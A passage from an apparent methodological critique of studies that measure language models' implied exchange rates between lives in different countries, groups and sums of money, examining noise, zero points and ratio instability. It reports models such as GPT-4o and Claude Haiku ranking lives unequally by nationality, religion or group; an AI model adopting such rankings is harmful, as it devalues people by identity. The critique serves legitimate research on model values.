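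Agents of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, were at the bottom of Haiku's list, at a rate of about 7,000 to 1 against undocumented immigrants. With a slope of 0.5 and a combined spread of 1, that rate implies a utility gap of 4.4 at equal numbers, so the agents would be chosen in about one vote in 200,000. No study collects enough votes to observe this directly. The rate therefore has to come from chains of comparisons with other groups, from the logarithmic curve, or from a very low slope, and the precise figure is close to meaningless.

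### Rates across writing tasks

Trhlik and colleagues tested whether exchange rates stay the same across their five contexts. For each pair of outcomes, they divided one utility by the other in each context, ignored the sign, and compared the largest ratio with the smallest. For the median pair, the largest was 2.47 times the smallest. Medians for individual models ranged from 1.69 for Llama-3.1-8B to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For saving a life compared with receiving $1 million or $100 million, the largest ratio was 1.89 times the smallest.

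These figures are not about the same quantity as the ten-to-one rate. With only one death averted and one year of life added per region, Trhlik and colleagues had no curve over numbers of lives and used the ratio of the utilities instead, measured from "no change" at zero. That ratio and the exchange rate can behave quite differently. In this invented example, K and L are outcomes that each save one life, in two different regions, and the slope is 0.5 throughout:

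| Context | Utility of K | Utility of L | Ratio of utilities | Lives in L equal to one in K |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| News article | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 2.7 |
| Reddit post | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.7 |
| School essay | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.33 | 7.4 |

The Reddit post has a ratio 50% higher than the news article's but the same number of lives, while the school essay has the same ratio as the news article but nearly three times as many lives. A ratio of 2 would mean "one of these is worth two of those" only if two lives had twice the utility of one, which contradicts the logarithmic curve.

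The first of these changes is another case of the arbitrary zero problem. If a model dislikes "no change" more in one context, the ratios in that context change even though its preferences between regions have not. Trhlik and colleagues report that Mistral Small 4 strongly disfavoured the status quo in Reddit posts. Mistral also had the most extreme shifts, with one pair in 20 changing by a factor of more than 155. The change in its zero point may partly explain this.

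The same problem affects the conclusion that the monetary equivalent of a life can nearly double between contexts. Suppose $1 million has a utility of 1.0 and $100 million has a utility of 1.5. If utility rises with the logarithm of money, a life with a utility of 1.2 is equivalent to about $6 million, and a life with a utility of 1.4 to about $40 million. The ratio of the life's utility to that of $1 million changes by 17%, but the monetary equivalent changes more than sixfold. The figure of 1.89 could therefore be far too low or far too high. The study's data could provide a better answer because they cover five sums from $1 to $100 million.

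Ratios are also unstable when the denominator is small. If an outcome's utility drops from 0.05 to 0.02, every ratio with that outcome in the denominator grows by a factor of 2.5, even though the change is smaller than most standard errors. This is probably why the ratios for a tenth of all pairs shifted by a factor of more than 22. Ignoring the sign can also hide real changes. If an outcome's utility moves from 0.1 to −0.1, the outcome has gone from better than "no change" to worse, but the ratio stays the same.

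When five estimates differ only by noise, the largest typically exceeds the smallest by about 2.3 standard deviations. A 40% error in each ratio would then be enough to produce a median of about 2.5. Trhlik and colleagues give no baseline for the spread expected from noise.

The real noise is probably lower. Each outcome took part in 980 votes per context, which might put the standard error of a utility at around 0.1, allowing for many lopsided comparisons. For utilities of about 1, each ratio would then be uncertain by about 14%, and noise alone would produce a median of about 1.4. By this rough estimate, noise alone would not explain 2.47. The typical shift between two contexts, 1.55 in the same data, is a less inflated summary, although noise raises it too.

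The result without reasoning is harder to tell from noise. When Trhlik and colleagues required Qwen to answer immediately, the median fell from 2.33 to 1.36. (Their appendix gives 2.47 as the figure with reasoning, but that is the result for all five models.) They conclude that reasoning amplifies the effect of context, but it may just add noise, as it seemed to for Llama in the country experiment.

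This doesn't contradict the claim that reasoning brings exchange rates closer to 1. Rates could be smaller on average and still vary more from one task to the next.

Because the votes are public, anyone could calculate the missing baseline by drawing five bootstrap resamples from a single context, treating them as five contexts, and dividing the largest value by the smallest as before. Repeating this many times would show how large the median is when the five differ only by noise.

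### Direction

Under the critic's rewording, GPT-4o still ranked lives in Nigeria above lives in Japan, and lives in Japan above lives in the United States. Its order of Muslims, atheists and Christians also stayed the same. Two random orders of three would both match the originals by chance one time in 36. However, the critic offered these only as example results, and the gaps under the new wording were small. Khan and colleagues also found that GPT-4o always chose "no preference" between single lives when it could, which suggests a weak leaning more than a firm ranking.

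Regional preferences may not keep their direction across contexts as reliably as they first appear to. The average correlation of 0.88 for human-life outcomes in the study by Trhlik and colleagues covers 14 outcomes, seven about deaths and seven about added years of life. If a model always ranked preventing a death above adding a year, but ordered the regions at random within each group, the expected correlation would still be 0.75. On that assumption, 0.88 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.5 between the regional orders themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.6's 0.98 would correspond to about 0.9, so its regional order is probably stable.

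Direction also differs between models. DeepSeek V3.1 put native-born Americans above immigrants, while Claude Haiku 4.5 put native-born Americans far below immigrants. A claim about direction therefore needs to specify the model and the exact phrase used for each group.

### Size

The sizes of the exchange rates do not hold up. For American and Japanese lives, the original study's rate of about 10 comes from GPT-4o's one-letter answers to one prompt. The rate was 6.2 in a rerun with the same wording and 1.7 when the options mentioned who dies. The critic concluded that the utilities are "not at all stable in numerical magnitudes across framings", and the researcher also reported that reasoning shrinks the rates.

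A direct test of the size would combine the two designs. Using 11 countries and five numbers of lives for each would give 55 outcomes and 1,485 pairs. Twenty votes on each pair in each of five contexts would take 148,500 queries per model, about a fifth more than Trhlik and colleagues used for their 50 outcomes. Researchers could then estimate the gap and the slope separately in each context and see which changes.
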